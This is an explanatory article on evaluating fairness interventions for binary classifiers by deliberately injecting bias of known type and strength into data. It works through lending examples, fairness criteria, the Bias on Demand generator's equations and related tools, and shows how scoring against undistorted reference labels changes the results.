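# Testing fairness interventions on data with deliberately added bias

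## Why researchers build biased data on purpose

A fairness intervention is a change to a model's training data, training procedure or outputs that aims to reduce unequal treatment of groups. Researchers have published hundreds of them for models that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or refuse. One way to test an intervention is to start with data that researchers treat as unbiased and add a distortion of known type and strength, which is called bias injection. They then train models on the distorted data with and without the intervention, and score both against the original outcomes.

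An ordinary lending case explains why anyone would go to that trouble. Suppose a lender has old files on 100 men and 100 women who applied for loans, and the files mark 60 of the men and 40 of the women as creditworthy. A model trained on those files approves 56 of the men and 44 of the women. The lender would like to know whether the model is unfair to women, and what to change if it is. But very different histories lead to exactly these files:

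- Only 40 of the women were creditworthy, perhaps because women in that market earn less.
- As many women as men were creditworthy, 60 in each hundred, and the loan officers who filled in the files wrongly marked 20 of those women down.
- The lender should have had files on 150 women, 90 of them creditworthy, which is again 60%. Fifty of the creditworthy women never got a file because branch staff sent them away.

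Recounting the labels won't distinguish these problems, and each needs a different remedy. The lender might have to correct labels, collect data on the missing women, or decide whether an income gap with unjust causes should count against an applicant. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* that different types of bias can leave very similar traces in a dataset. One of their examples is a lending model trained on loan officers' past decisions instead of actual repayments.

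Real lenders are in much the same position. In *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring*, a guide for lenders, Caire and Fernandez Vidal (2024) recommend starting with a table of approvals and repayments by gender, but warn that the table does not explain why the rates differ. They cite evidence for several explanations. Female borrowers repay better on average than male borrowers, which suggests that lenders hold women to a higher standard. In many places women are less likely than men to have land, a house or a car in their own name, so a score based on formal ownership can understate their ability to repay. In an experiment they cite, loan requests from women had an approval rate 18.3% lower than otherwise identical requests from men.

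Low representation of women in lenders' datasets also drives a high risk of future bias, according to the data.org project page *Women's World Banking*. In *Check Your Bias!*, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly (2022) describe audits of three lenders in India, Mexico and Colombia. The auditors expected to find bias in nearly any portfolio, but they found all three lenders "mostly fair", and the biases that did emerge came from side inquiries. Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly add that biases in the data, in loan officers and in algorithms may interact and then become hard to separate.

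### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that turns what the lender knows about an applicant (the features, such as income or years in the same job) into a decision. Logistic regression is the most common classifier in fairness research, according to *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 341 publications. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\theta^{T}x})$, where $x$ stands for the features and $\theta$ for the weights. It approves the applicant if the probability reaches a threshold, usually one half. Training means choosing the weights that best reproduce the recorded labels. If loan officers gave creditworthy women worse labels than they deserved, a classifier that fits those labels well will tend to underrate such women too.

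Here are the lender's 200 applicants again, by gender, recorded label and the model's decision:

| | Men, creditworthy | Men, not creditworthy | Women, creditworthy | Women, not creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

$A$ is the sensitive attribute (0 for men, 1 for women), $Y$ is the label (1 for creditworthy) and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 for approved). Four fairness criteria recur in the literature.

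- *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$. The model fails, with 56% against 44%. Some papers report the ratio instead, here 79%, which falls just short of the "80% rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports.
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$. The model passes, since 48 of 60 and 32 of 40 are both 80%.
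- *Equalized odds* adds equal false positive rates: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=1)$. The model passes again, with 8 of 40 and 12 of 60, both 20%.
- *Predictive parity* requires that approved applicants be equally likely to deserve approval: $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=1)$. The model fails, with 48 of 56 (86%) against 32 of 44 (73%).

When base rates differ, as they do here (60% and 40%), a model that meets equalized odds can approve both groups at the same rate only if it approves uncreditworthy applicants at the same rate as creditworthy ones. The share of approved applicants who are creditworthy then equals each group's base rate, so predictive parity fails.

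Researchers therefore have to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on how far they trust the labels. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) aimed for similar approval rates because historical labels may be biased against a group. They wrote that when it is possible to tell whether past decisions were right, true outcomes may explain a difference in approval rates, and criteria based on errors may suit better. Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics across 324 publications with experiments, and 45% of the publications used only one.

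### Three places to intervene

Interventions can act on the training data, the training procedure, or a finished model and its outputs. The survey by Hort and colleagues includes 123 publications on the first type, 212 on the second and 56 on the third, with some publications counted under more than one type.

Reweighing, one of the methods that act on data, leaves each record unchanged but adjusts its weight in training. It gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated. In the lender's files, a creditworthy woman would get a weight of 1.25 and a creditworthy man about 0.83. Massaging instead changes labels, using a ranking model to find borderline cases. It switches equal numbers of women from negative to positive and men from positive to negative.

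Blinding, or fairness through unawareness, removes the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs, but other features may carry the same information. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) found that signals of gender remained in the non-sensitive features of a Taiwanese credit default dataset.

Constrained training fits a model's weights to the labels as closely as possible while keeping a measure of unfairness below a limit. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary, the line in feature space that separates approvals from refusals.

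On the output side, group-specific thresholds leave the scores unchanged and give each group its own cut-off, set to meet the chosen fairness criterion. Reject-option relabelling changes decisions only for people whose scores are close to the cut-off, approving those in the disadvantaged group and rejecting those in the advantaged group.

Most of these methods make sense only for data produced in certain ways. Massaging suits the lender whose officers marked 20 women down, because some of the women's labels are wrong. If the labels were already accurate, massaging would make some of them false.

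### What the usual benchmarks leave open

Most researchers test interventions on a few public datasets. Of the 324 publications with experiments in the survey, 77% used Adult, a set of 1994 US census records labeled by whether income was above $50,000. COMPAS, which comes from software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, appeared in 51%, and German credit in 30%. All three have drawn serious criticism. Ding and colleagues showed that the measured fairness of models and interventions on Adult depends on the income threshold, and Bao and colleagues objected to using COMPAS as a generic test case without considering its criminal justice setting.

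Cleaner versions of these datasets would still not show which intervention fixes which bias because, as Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) argue in *No evaluation without fair representation*, nobody knows what kind of bias the datasets contain, or how much. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on a data generator, likewise says that "we never know the true bias". If reweighing helps on Adult and does nothing on COMPAS, a researcher cannot tell why the results differ or predict what will happen on a third dataset.

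Their other reason is that researchers usually set aside part of the same dataset for testing, so the labels treated as correct answers share the bias of the training labels. A model that rightly approves a woman whom the loan officer marked down is then scored as wrong. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested models on biased data in their 2023 comparison of 17 methods, the most comprehensive that Legast and colleagues discuss.

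### The experiment in five steps

If the trouble is that nobody knows the bias, a researcher can put it there. Legast and colleagues build on a framework by Favier and colleagues that supposes a fair world and treats the available data as a distorted picture of it. With real data the distortion has already happened, out of sight. In the experiment the researcher does the distorting:

1. Start with unbiased data. Some researchers generate imaginary people from equations, and others take a real dataset that shows little difference between groups. The labels at this stage are the reference labels.
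2. Inject a bias. For the lender this could mean relabelling 20 of 60 creditworthy women as uncreditworthy, or deleting 50 of 90. The labels that come out of this step are the recorded labels.
3. Train an ordinary model on the distorted data, as a baseline.
4. Apply the intervention, before, during or after training according to its type, and keep everything else the same.
5. Score both models, for accuracy and for fairness, on people whom neither model saw in training, against the reference labels.

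The researcher can then go back to step 2 and change the strength or type of bias. If massaging recovers the reference labels when officers mislabel women but fails when women are missing, the researcher knows that the type of bias caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This method relies on the assumption in step 1 that the original data are unbiased. Researchers can stipulate this for data they generate, but calling a real dataset unbiased is a judgement that others may dispute.

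### From toy data to general generators

Fairness researchers first used artificial data mostly to show off a single method. Hort and colleagues found 54 publications in which researchers created synthetic datasets to evaluate their own interventions. The datasets ranged from a few hundred records to more than 100,000, though some publications did not state the size. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues introduced a dataset with three inputs (SAT score, IQ and gender) and one outcome (admission to a college course).

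Later papers copied Zafar and colleagues' design more than any other; the survey lists eight adaptations. The procedure first generates 4,000 labels, positive or negative at random. Each person gets two features, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on (2, 2) if the label is positive and on (−2, −2) if it is negative. To assign the sensitive attribute, the procedure rotates the person's point by an angle $\phi$ and compares how probable the rotated point is under each distribution. The moreVprobable it is under the positive distribution relative to the negative one, the more likely the person is to be assigned to group 1. Group and label are strongly correlated when the angle is near zero, and less so as it widens. Zafar and colleagues tried $\pi/4$ and $\pi/8$. Their fairness constraint rotated the decision boundary, and rotated it further when the correlation was stronger. This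 undid the rotation they had used to create the disparity, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

That is a good demonstration that the constraint works as intended, but it is not yet the five-step experiment because it uses the same labels for training and scoring. The angle determines how strongly group and label are associated, but not whether the association reflects an injustice, a recording error or a fact. An intervention can therefore meet its fairness target on such data without anyone being able to check whether its decisions have moved closer to the truth.

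*Synthetic Data for Social Good* (Howe, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2017) is mostly about privacy, but one short section proposes "intentionally biased datasets" for exploring extreme cases. Its example is a cluster of job applicants with similar skills and experience, all white except for one Black candidate. If a hiring model rejects that candidate and accepts the others, there is evidence of illegal unequal treatment. Howe and colleagues wanted to test finished systems, especially purchased ones whose workings the buyer cannot inspect, rather than compare interventions. For these tests they wanted realistic inputs that historical data might never contain.

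*Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy, 2021) provides up to 37,607 simulated mortgage applicants, with many details about each, including occupation, income and house value. It treats younger people as the disadvantaged group. A user can change the age that divides the groups and the credit score that divides good borrowers from bad, and can add noise. These controls change how lopsided the data are, but the user can't specify whether the lopsidedness comes from mislabelled people, missing people or real differences.

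Generators with a separate control for each mechanism appeared in 2022. Castelnovo and colleagues, most of them at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, modelled historical bias, measurement bias, selection bias (which they call representation bias) and the omission of a relevant variable. They combined these into 25 scenarios and tested standard interventions on them. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues published *Bias on Demand* in 2023, and other researchers have since used its equations. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) simplified them for yes-or-no features, and Legast and colleagues used the formula for label bias from *Bias on Demand* to distort real datasets.

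The approach is now fairly common. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates loan applicants, each with a salary and a city zone, and has a separate setting for the size of each bias. *FairSelect* (2026) does something similar for clinical prediction, with a series of datasets that each isolate one source of bias. *JANUS* lets a user inject a bias of an exact size at a chosen point in a causal diagram. Its paper calls it the first rigorous testbed for fairness algorithms, though the generators of 2022 and 2023 could fairly be called the first.

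Most synthetic data is made for purposes other than adding bias. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) surveys these uses, including privacy protection, which is easy to confuse with bias injection. For privacy, a generator imitates a sensitive dataset so that the owner can share the imitation. The imitation may carry over an unknown amount of the original's bias, and the privacy protection can alter that bias further. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests interventions at all three stages on data of this kind, but it studies how privacy protection changes their effect and does not set the bias itself.

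Generating "fair" synthetic data is the opposite of bias injection. A generator learns from a biased dataset and produces a less biased one, which a developer can then use to train a model. Because the generator intervenes on the training data to reduce bias, it needs testing like other fairness interventions.

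## How a generator writes each bias into the data

*Bias on Demand*, a Python package by Baumann and colleagues, generates a population of imaginary people one variable at a time. Most types of bias have their own numeric setting, so a researcher can increase one bias and leave the others at zero. Most of the generator's equations are the same as in the 2022 version by Castelnovo and colleagues.

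### Building the population

Take loan applicants again. The program first assigns each one to a group by flipping a coin:

$$A \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_A)$$

Here $A=1$ marks the disadvantaged group, women in this example, and $p_A$ is the chance of landing in it. Each applicant then gets a resource $R$, which can be anything that really affects the outcome, such as salary or skill:

$$R = N_R - \beta_h^R A, \qquad N_R \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(k_R, \theta_R)$$

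$N_R$ is drawn at random from a gamma distribution, which, like the distribution of salaries, has no negative values and a long right tail. (Castelnovo and colleagues used a normal distribution, which is symmetrical.) Because $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the other term subtracts $\beta_h^R$ from every woman's salary and doesn't change men's salaries. The $h$ stands for historical bias, and the superscript names the penalized variable.

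The second feature, $Q$, is a whole number from 0 to $K$. Baumann and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a zone of the city.

$$Q \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(K, p_Q), \qquad p_Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_{RQ}R-\beta_h^Q A}}$$

This amounts to flipping $K$ weighted coins and counting the heads. A high $Q$ counts against the applicant in the next equation, so higher-numbered zones are worse. A positive $\alpha_{RQ}$ puts richer people in better zones, and a positive $\beta_h^Q$ puts women in worse zones than men with the same salary.

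Finally the program combines everything into a score $S$ and turns the score into a label:

$$S = \alpha_R R - \alpha_Q Q - \beta_h^Y A + N_S, \qquad N_S \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_S^2)$$

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } S > c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$S$ is the applicant's underlying ability to repay, which is hidden from the model. $N_S$ is luck, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and $c$ is a cut-off. Throughout, the $\alpha$ parameters set ordinary relationships between variables and the $\beta$ parameters set biases.

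Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper with its supplement, gives the values behind the experiments:

| Parameter | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p_A$ | Chance of belonging to the disadvantaged group | 0.5 |
| $k_R$, $\theta_R$ | Shape and scale of the resource distribution | 2 and 3 |
| $K$ | Highest possible $Q$ | 3 |
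| $\alpha_{RQ}$ | How strongly resources lower $Q$ | 0 |
| $\alpha_R$ | Weight of $R$ in the score | 1 |
| $\alpha_Q$ | Weight of $Q$, which lowers the score | 2 |
| $\sigma_S$ | Spread of the luck term | 2 |
| each $\beta$ | Strength of one bias | 0 to 9 |

Each dataset has 100,000 people, two thirds of them for training and the rest for testing.

The table makes it possible to work out how big a given bias is. With no bias, the variance of the score is 25, of which $R$ contributes 18, $Q$ contributes 3 and luck contributes 4. The standard deviation is therefore 5. Setting $\beta_h^Y$ to 5 moves every woman down by one standard deviation, and the top setting of 9 moves her down by nearly two, which is an enormous penalty. (The supplement's text describes $\alpha_Q$ as smaller than $\alpha_R$, which contradicts its own table. $R$ matters more in either case, because it varies far more than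 $Q$ does.)

The effect of the penalty on $Q$ is limited, however, because no zone is worse than 3. Women's average $Q$ starts at 1.5, so the penalty can lower their average score by at most 3. The drop is already about 2.9 when $\beta_h^Q$ reaches 4, and Baumann reports that unfairness levels off at about that point.

### Biases that change people's lives

Historical bias is a real difference between groups in a feature or outcome that is held to result from past or present injustice. The generator can introduce it in three places, and arrows from cause to effect show how they differ:

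- With a penalty on $R$, an arrow runs from $A$ to $R$ and another from $R$ to $Y$. Women earn less, and for that reason fewer of them can repay.
- With a penalty on $Q$, the path runs from $A$ to $Q$ to $Y$. Women live in worse zones, and the zone hurts their ability to repay.
- With a penalty on $Y$, an arrow runs straight from $A$ to $Y$. Women are less able to repay than men with the same salary in the same zone.

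Only in the last case do a man and a woman with identical features have different chances of a positive label.

Castelnovo and colleagues used five combinations of these: no historical bias, bias on $R$, bias on $Y$, bias on both, and a case in which the effects cancel out. In that last case, women might earn less but live in better zones, and end up as creditworthy as men. An auditor who looked only at repayment would see no difference between the groups and conclude that there was no historical bias.

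Baumann and colleagues make clear that the label "historical bias" depends on the moral assumption that the groups have the same potential and would have done equally well without unfair treatment. They contrast two worldviews that Friedler and colleagues named. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the measured differences between people are accurate and acting on them is legitimate. Under "We are All Equal", any measured difference between groups must come from faulty observation. Historical bias doesn't fit neatly into either view, because the difference, such as a pay gap, is real and accurately measured but unfair in origin. Someone who holds the first view could find no bias in a dataset with $\beta_h^R=2$.

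The generator starts with men and women equal. When every $\beta$ is zero, nothing in the equations depends on $A$, so the two groups differ only by chance.

Historical bias also affects the reference labels. The program subtracts the penalty before it computes $Y$, so a woman who cannot repay because of $\beta_h^R$ has a true label of 0, and a model that refuses her counts as accurate. The "unbiased" outcome in these experiments therefore has no recording errors but still reflects past injustice.

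### Biases that change only the records

The remaining biases leave people's circumstances as they are and distort what the lender knows about them.

**Measurement bias on a feature.** The model receives a stand-in for $R$, called a proxy:

$$P_R = R - \beta_m^R A + N_{P_R}, \qquad N_{P_R} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{P_R}^2)$$

The $m$ stands for measurement. $R$ still determines $Y$, but arrows from both $R$ and $A$ lead to $P_R$, and the model receives only $P_R$. Formal land ownership can be such a proxy for wealth. The noise term has a standard deviation of 2 and affects both groups, so the men's records contain errors too, but theirs average out to zero.

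**Label bias.** The program makes a distorted copy of the score and applies the cut-off to that:

$$P_S = S - \beta_m^Y A + N_{P_S}, \qquad N_{P_S} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{P_S}^2)$$

$$P_Y = 1 \text{ if } P_S > c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$P_Y$ is the recorded label and $Y$ is the reference label. Arrows lead from the true outcome and from $A$ to $P_Y$. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which bank clerks enforce repayment deadlines less strictly for men. Men then appear in the files to repay more often, although they are no more creditworthy than women.

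The formula also determines which women get the wrong label. Without noise, a woman loses her positive label only if her true score is above the cut-off by no more than $\beta_m^Y$. This is a reasonable model of an officer who is a little too strict with women, but a poor model of one who rejects women at random or rejects all of them. Noise adds some errors in both directions for both groups, even when $\beta_m^Y$ is zero.

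**Selection bias.** The program removes people from the data. A parameter $p_u$ sets the size of the disadvantaged group as a proportion of the advantaged group, and the program keeps the women with the lowest $R$. Arrows therefore run from both $A$ and $R$ to whether a person has a record. Suppose the two groups start out equally large, $p_u$ is 0.5, and the program keeps exactly the poorer half of the women. Then none of the remaining women has an $R$ above about 5, and their average is about 2.8, against 6 for the men. The women as a group look much poorer than they are, even though every remaining record is accurate.

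Deleting women at random is a much milder distortion. Castelnovo and colleagues did this in their 25 scenarios and called it representation bias. Baumann and colleagues used that name only for deletion based on $R$, after finding that random deletion had no effect on fairness or accuracy until hardly any women were left. Comparing the two papers' results for "representation bias" would therefore be misleading, because they come from different kinds of deletion.

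**Omitted-variable bias.** The program generates the data as usual, then drops the column for $R$ before training. $R$ still affects $Y$, but the model can use only $A$ and $Q$. If men and women have the same resources, the model becomes less accurate without favouring either group. If women earn less, a model trained on sex but not salary can use sex as a rough guide to salary, in which case it will underrate a well-paid woman. The omission makes an existing bias worse but does not create one.

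### The same penalty in four places

A small example shows how much depends on where the penalty falls. Ignore $Q$ and all the noise, give $R$ a weight of 1, and fix the cut-off at 4. A man and a woman both start with $R=5$. His score is 5, so he is creditworthy and his file says so. She takes a penalty of 2, in a different place each time:

| Where her penalty falls | True feature | Recorded feature | True label | Recorded label |
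|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias on $R$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement bias on $R$ | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Historical bias on $Y$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Label bias | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With historical bias on $R$, she earns 3 and would fail to repay, as would a man who earns 3. With measurement bias on $R$, she earns 5 and can repay, but her file lists her salary as 3. A lender with enough files like hers could notice the problem, because women would repay loans that men with the same recorded salary could not.

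Historical bias on $Y$ and label bias produce the same record for this applicant, with a salary of 5 and a label of 0. Under historical bias she would have defaulted, whereas under label bias she would have repaid. A researcher can tell the two apart here only because the generator also stores the true label.

### A cut-off that moves

The fixed cut-off of 4 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the real generator uses a mean. Castelnovo and colleagues put the cut-off at the mean of $S$. Baumann and colleagues put it at the mean of the distorted score $P_S$, and use that same cut-off for both the true and the recorded labels. They chose a mean so that neither group would have almost all positive or almost all negative labels.

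When the cut-off for creditworthiness is the average score, adding bias moves the cut-off too. If half the applicants are women and each loses 2 points, the average falls by 1, say from 4 to 3. A man with a score of 3.5 then becomes creditworthy, although his score hasn't changed. A woman whose score drops from 5.5 to 3.5 keeps the positive label she would have lost under a fixed cut-off of 4. The same penalty therefore takes positive labels from fewer women than it would with a fixed cut-off, and some of the gap between the groups comes from men gaining positive labels.

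Under label bias, the 2023 version changes the true labels as well as the recorded ones. The penalty is supposed to affect only the recorded labels, but it lowers the mean of $P_S$, which the true labels also depend on. With the values in Baumann's thesis, the cut-off starts at 3 and falls by half of $\beta_m^Y$, reaching −1.5 at the strongest setting. By the generator's equations, the share of applicants who are truly creditworthy then rises from about 45% to about 83%. Comparing a model's accuracy at a label bias of 1 with its accuracy at 9 therefore involves different reference labels as well as different amounts of bias. The 2022 version avoids this because the mean of the true score does not change when only the record changes.

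### Why the equations are so simple

Baumann and colleagues wanted a readable generator that covered all the main types of bias, and they acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible designs. Three of their simplifications matter for anyone who uses the results.

Nearly every bias is a linear shift, meaning that it takes the same amount from everyone in the disadvantaged group. This makes the strength of a bias easy to set and to compare. It also produces some odd people. At $\beta_h^R=9$, about 80% of the women have a negative $R$, so it is hard to go on thinking of $R$ as a salary. Real groups may also differ in their spread rather than their average, or the penalty may depend on a person's other characteristics. The supplement tries a version of the second possibility, with $\tilde{R}$ as the median resource:

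$$P_S = S - \beta_m^Y A\,(\mathbf{1}_{R<\tilde{R}} - \mathbf{1}_{R\ge\tilde{R}}) + N_{P_S}$$

The term in brackets is 1 for people below the median and −1 for everyone else. Clerks in this version are too strict with poorer women and too lenient with richer ones. This change alters which interventions work, so the shape of a bias can matter as much as its strength.

The group variable has only two values. This suits most fairness criteria, which compare one group with another, but it cannot represent a penalty that applies, for example, to older women but not to younger ones.

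The noise terms are also independent of each other and of the group. Someone who was lucky with salary is no more likely to be lucky with repayment, and errors in the file are unrelated to either kind of luck. This independence allows one bias to be switched off without disturbing the others. In real data, biases can share a cause. A career break, for instance, could lower a woman's salary and also leave gaps in her credit file, so historical bias and measurement bias would rise and fall together.

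Baumann's supplement shows how to subtract a group penalty in the same way from a model's prediction, which would represent an unfair algorithm, or from the final decision someone makes with that prediction, which would represent an unfair use of a fair algorithm. The experiments include only bias in the data.

### Richer data, or a longer menu

Two other tools make different trade-offs. The mortgage data of Blanzeisky and colleagues look much more like a real lender's files. Each applicant has 18 features, including location (Dublin, Cork and other parts of Ireland), one of 14 employment sectors, education, family composition, loan term, and the ratio of repayments to income. The features interact because the simulation that produced them draws on research into what influences mortgage approvals. The data come in three sizes, and the two smaller sets have 3,493 and 13,231 applicants.

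The user can adjust "bias" only by moving the cut-offs for age and credit score or by adding noise. Blanzeisky and colleagues also supply ready-made versions with a 25% imbalance in the labels and a 30% imbalance between the age groups. On the medium-sized version, a logistic regression failed the 80% rule. They tried two remedies for what they call underestimation, where a model gives a group fewer positive predictions than the group has positive labels. Both corrected the underestimation with little loss of accuracy.

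None of these controls falsifies anyone's record. A 33-year-old applicant may move from the older group to the younger one, but her income, score and history stay the same, and she has only one label under each setting of the controls. Researchers therefore can't use the data to test whether a method recovers the truth from falsified records.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for adding bias to data. The user supplies a dataset, picks a standard benchmark such as Adult, or has the tool generate synthetic people, choosing the number and type of features, their distributions and the group sizes. The tool treats this data as unbiased and then distorts the training portion. The user can add representation, measurement, sampling or label bias, or several of these at once.

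The sandbox's most useful option is probably the ability to aim a bias at part of a group. For example, a user can delete only the women with positive labels, which is closer to what the branch staff did when they sent creditworthy women away than deletion by $R$ is. *Bias on Demand* removes women with high resources, most but not all of whom would have been creditworthy.

The sandbox does not offer historical bias as an option. It accepts its starting data as correct, so it has no record of how people's lives would have gone without an injustice. A generator that creates the people can produce that record by leaving the penalty out. Users of the sandbox can still generate groups with different base rates, as Akpinar and colleagues do in one of their experiments.

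The choice of starting data matters more for this tool than for a generator. If a user loads real files in which loan officers have already scored women too low, the tool uses those scores as its unbiased baseline and adds a second layer of bias on top. Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases already in the real dataset.

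## Keeping an undistorted copy of the labels, and scoring against it

*Bias on Demand* stores a true label and a recorded label for every simulated person, so researchers can always score against the true one. Real datasets usually have only one label per person. Researchers who want both realistic data and a trustworthy reference have four main options, and each leaves them with less control over the bias or less certainty about the true labels.

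### Finding a reference in real data

The simplest way is to take a real dataset, keep its labels as the reference and distort a copy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, describe this as declaring "by fiat" that the original labels are unbiased. This assumption is easier to accept when the groups already have similar outcomes. Legast and colleagues chose school records in which the pass rates of boys and girls differ by less than six percentage points. Wick and colleagues dropped people from the COMPAS dataset until both groups had the same rate of reoffending.

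Such data comes from real people, so it includes correlations and noise that a simulation tends to leave out, and the researcher still decides what bias to add and how much. But nobody can guarantee that the original labels are fair. If teachers wrongly failed ten boys and wrongly passed ten others, the boys' pass rate would still look fair. The method also rules out many datasets with large gaps between groups, which are the ones people most want to know about.

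A second method builds artificial people from a real dataset. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In 2019 Cardoso, Meira and colleagues fitted such networks to real data, changed the probabilities linking the sensitive attribute to the outcome, and drew artificial people from the altered network. This gives the researcher unlimited records and control over the amount of bias, but it keeps only the relationships that the network captured. The artificial people also have no second label without the added bias, so Cardoso and colleagues tested their models on the original datasets. As Legast and colleagues point out, some of those datasets were already biased. A model that removed the old bias along with the added bias would have scored lower as a result.

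Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, joined pairs of unrelated datasets. One pair consisted of 180 records about backache and 19,020 telescope readings. The backache label became the outcome to predict, and the label from the telescope data became the sensitive attribute. For each dataset they trained a generator that produces features to match a given label. They then drew an outcome and a group together, generated one set of features for each, and combined the two sets, either side by side or by multiplying every feature in one set by every feature in the other. A bias level $b$ between 0 and 1 controls how outcome and group go together:

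$$P_b = (1-b)\,P_{\min} + b\,P_{\max}$$

The outcome and the group are independent under $P_{\min}$ and as strongly associated as their overall frequencies allow under $P_{\max}$. If half the records have a positive outcome and half belong to each group, a bias level of 0.5 gives positive outcomes to 75% of one group and 25% of the other.

With this arrangement, the researcher knows which information comes from the group and can regenerate a record with only the group changed. If a model's output then changes, the model is discriminating. Castiglione and colleagues used this to evaluate tests for discrimination against individuals. On eight fused datasets, a test that flags models that are sensitive to any small change in the inputs had an average precision of 0.29 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. One version of their own test, which looks for sensitivity to features that predict the group, scored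 0.82 to 1.00.

The patterns within each half come from real data, but each record combines a back patient's data with a telescope reading, so no record describes a real person. Castiglione and colleagues also discarded every feature that wasn't a continuous number. The bias in their data is historical bias, so there are no falsified labels for an intervention to correct.

The fourth method is to collect a second set of labels for real people. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, Lenders and Calders (2023) argue that simulated data are unlikely to capture the full complexity and noise of real decisions. They took records of students whose results were known and asked people to predict how the students had done. They then turned the predicted grades into yes-or-no labels, as Lenders (2024) describes in a doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*. The predictions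 serve as the recorded labels and the actual results as the reference labels. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) report that the people making the predictions were biased against men.

Here the bias comes from human judgement, and no researcher had to decide in advance which men it would affect. But nobody can double the bias, remove it or swap it for another type. The participants saw only some of each student's features, so their predictions contain honest mistakes as well as prejudice. The actual results may contain some bias too.

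### The same decisions, scored twice

To see what a researcher gains from scoring against undistorted labels, suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of them qualified. In the files, 20 of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group are labeled unqualified, and everyone else is labeled correctly.

A perfect classifier approves exactly the 50 qualified people in each group. Scored against the recorded labels, it has an accuracy of 90%, because 20 of its 200 decisions count as mistakes. All 20 are approvals of people in the disadvantaged group who were recorded as unqualified, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 70 (about 0.29) in that group and 0 in the advantaged group.

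A classifier that copies the recorded labels looks much better when scored against them, with 100% accuracy and an equalized-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) of 0. Against the reference labels, its accuracy is 90% because it refuses 20 qualified people. It approves only 30 of the 50 qualified people in the disadvantaged group, compared with all 50 in the advantaged group, a gap of 0.4.

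Suppose the copying classifier approves 50 people in one group and 30 in the other. Someone repairs it by approving 20 more people from the disadvantaged group, but those 20 are in fact unqualified.

| Classifier | Accuracy, recorded labels | Gap, recorded labels | Accuracy, reference labels | Gap, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 0.29 | 100% | 0 |
| Copies the files | 100% | 0 | 90% | 0.4 |
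| Copies the files, then approves the wrong 20 | 90% | 0.29 | 80% | 0.4 |

The perfect classifier and the botched repair have identical scores on the recorded labels, and both satisfy demographic parity. Equal opportunity doesn't distinguish them either, because all three classifiers approve everyone recorded as qualified and so satisfy it on the recorded labels.

The copying classifier is an extreme case. A model would need features that reveal which qualified people have wrong labels in the files to copy those labels this well for people it had never seen. If the errors were random, it could learn that the disadvantaged group has fewer positive labels, but not which individuals lost theirs.

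A test set can also mislead when every label in it is correct. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people, and half of the qualified ones are deleted, leaving 25 qualified people out of 75. A perfect classifier now approves 1/3 of that group, compared with 1/2 of the other. It still has perfect accuracy and satisfies equalized odds, but it appears to violate demographic parity.

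Correcting that apparent violation does harm. To raise the approval rate among the remaining 75 people to 1/2, a classifier that already approves the 25 qualified people must also approve a quarter of the 50 unqualified people. In the full group of 100, it would then approve all 50 qualified people and a quarter of the 50 unqualified people, or 62.5% of the group, leaving the advantaged group with the lower approval rate.

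### An early test with an invented group

Botched repairs of this kind can score well in practice. In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) built a deliberately naive intervention that randomly changes some of a model's refusals in the disadvantaged group to approvals until the groups' approval rates match. On the Adult census data, with logistic regression, it was competitive by the usual scores with a published method that re-encodes each record to hide group membership. The naive intervention had an error rate of 20.8% and a gap in approval rates of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 23.0% and 0.2 points for the published method.

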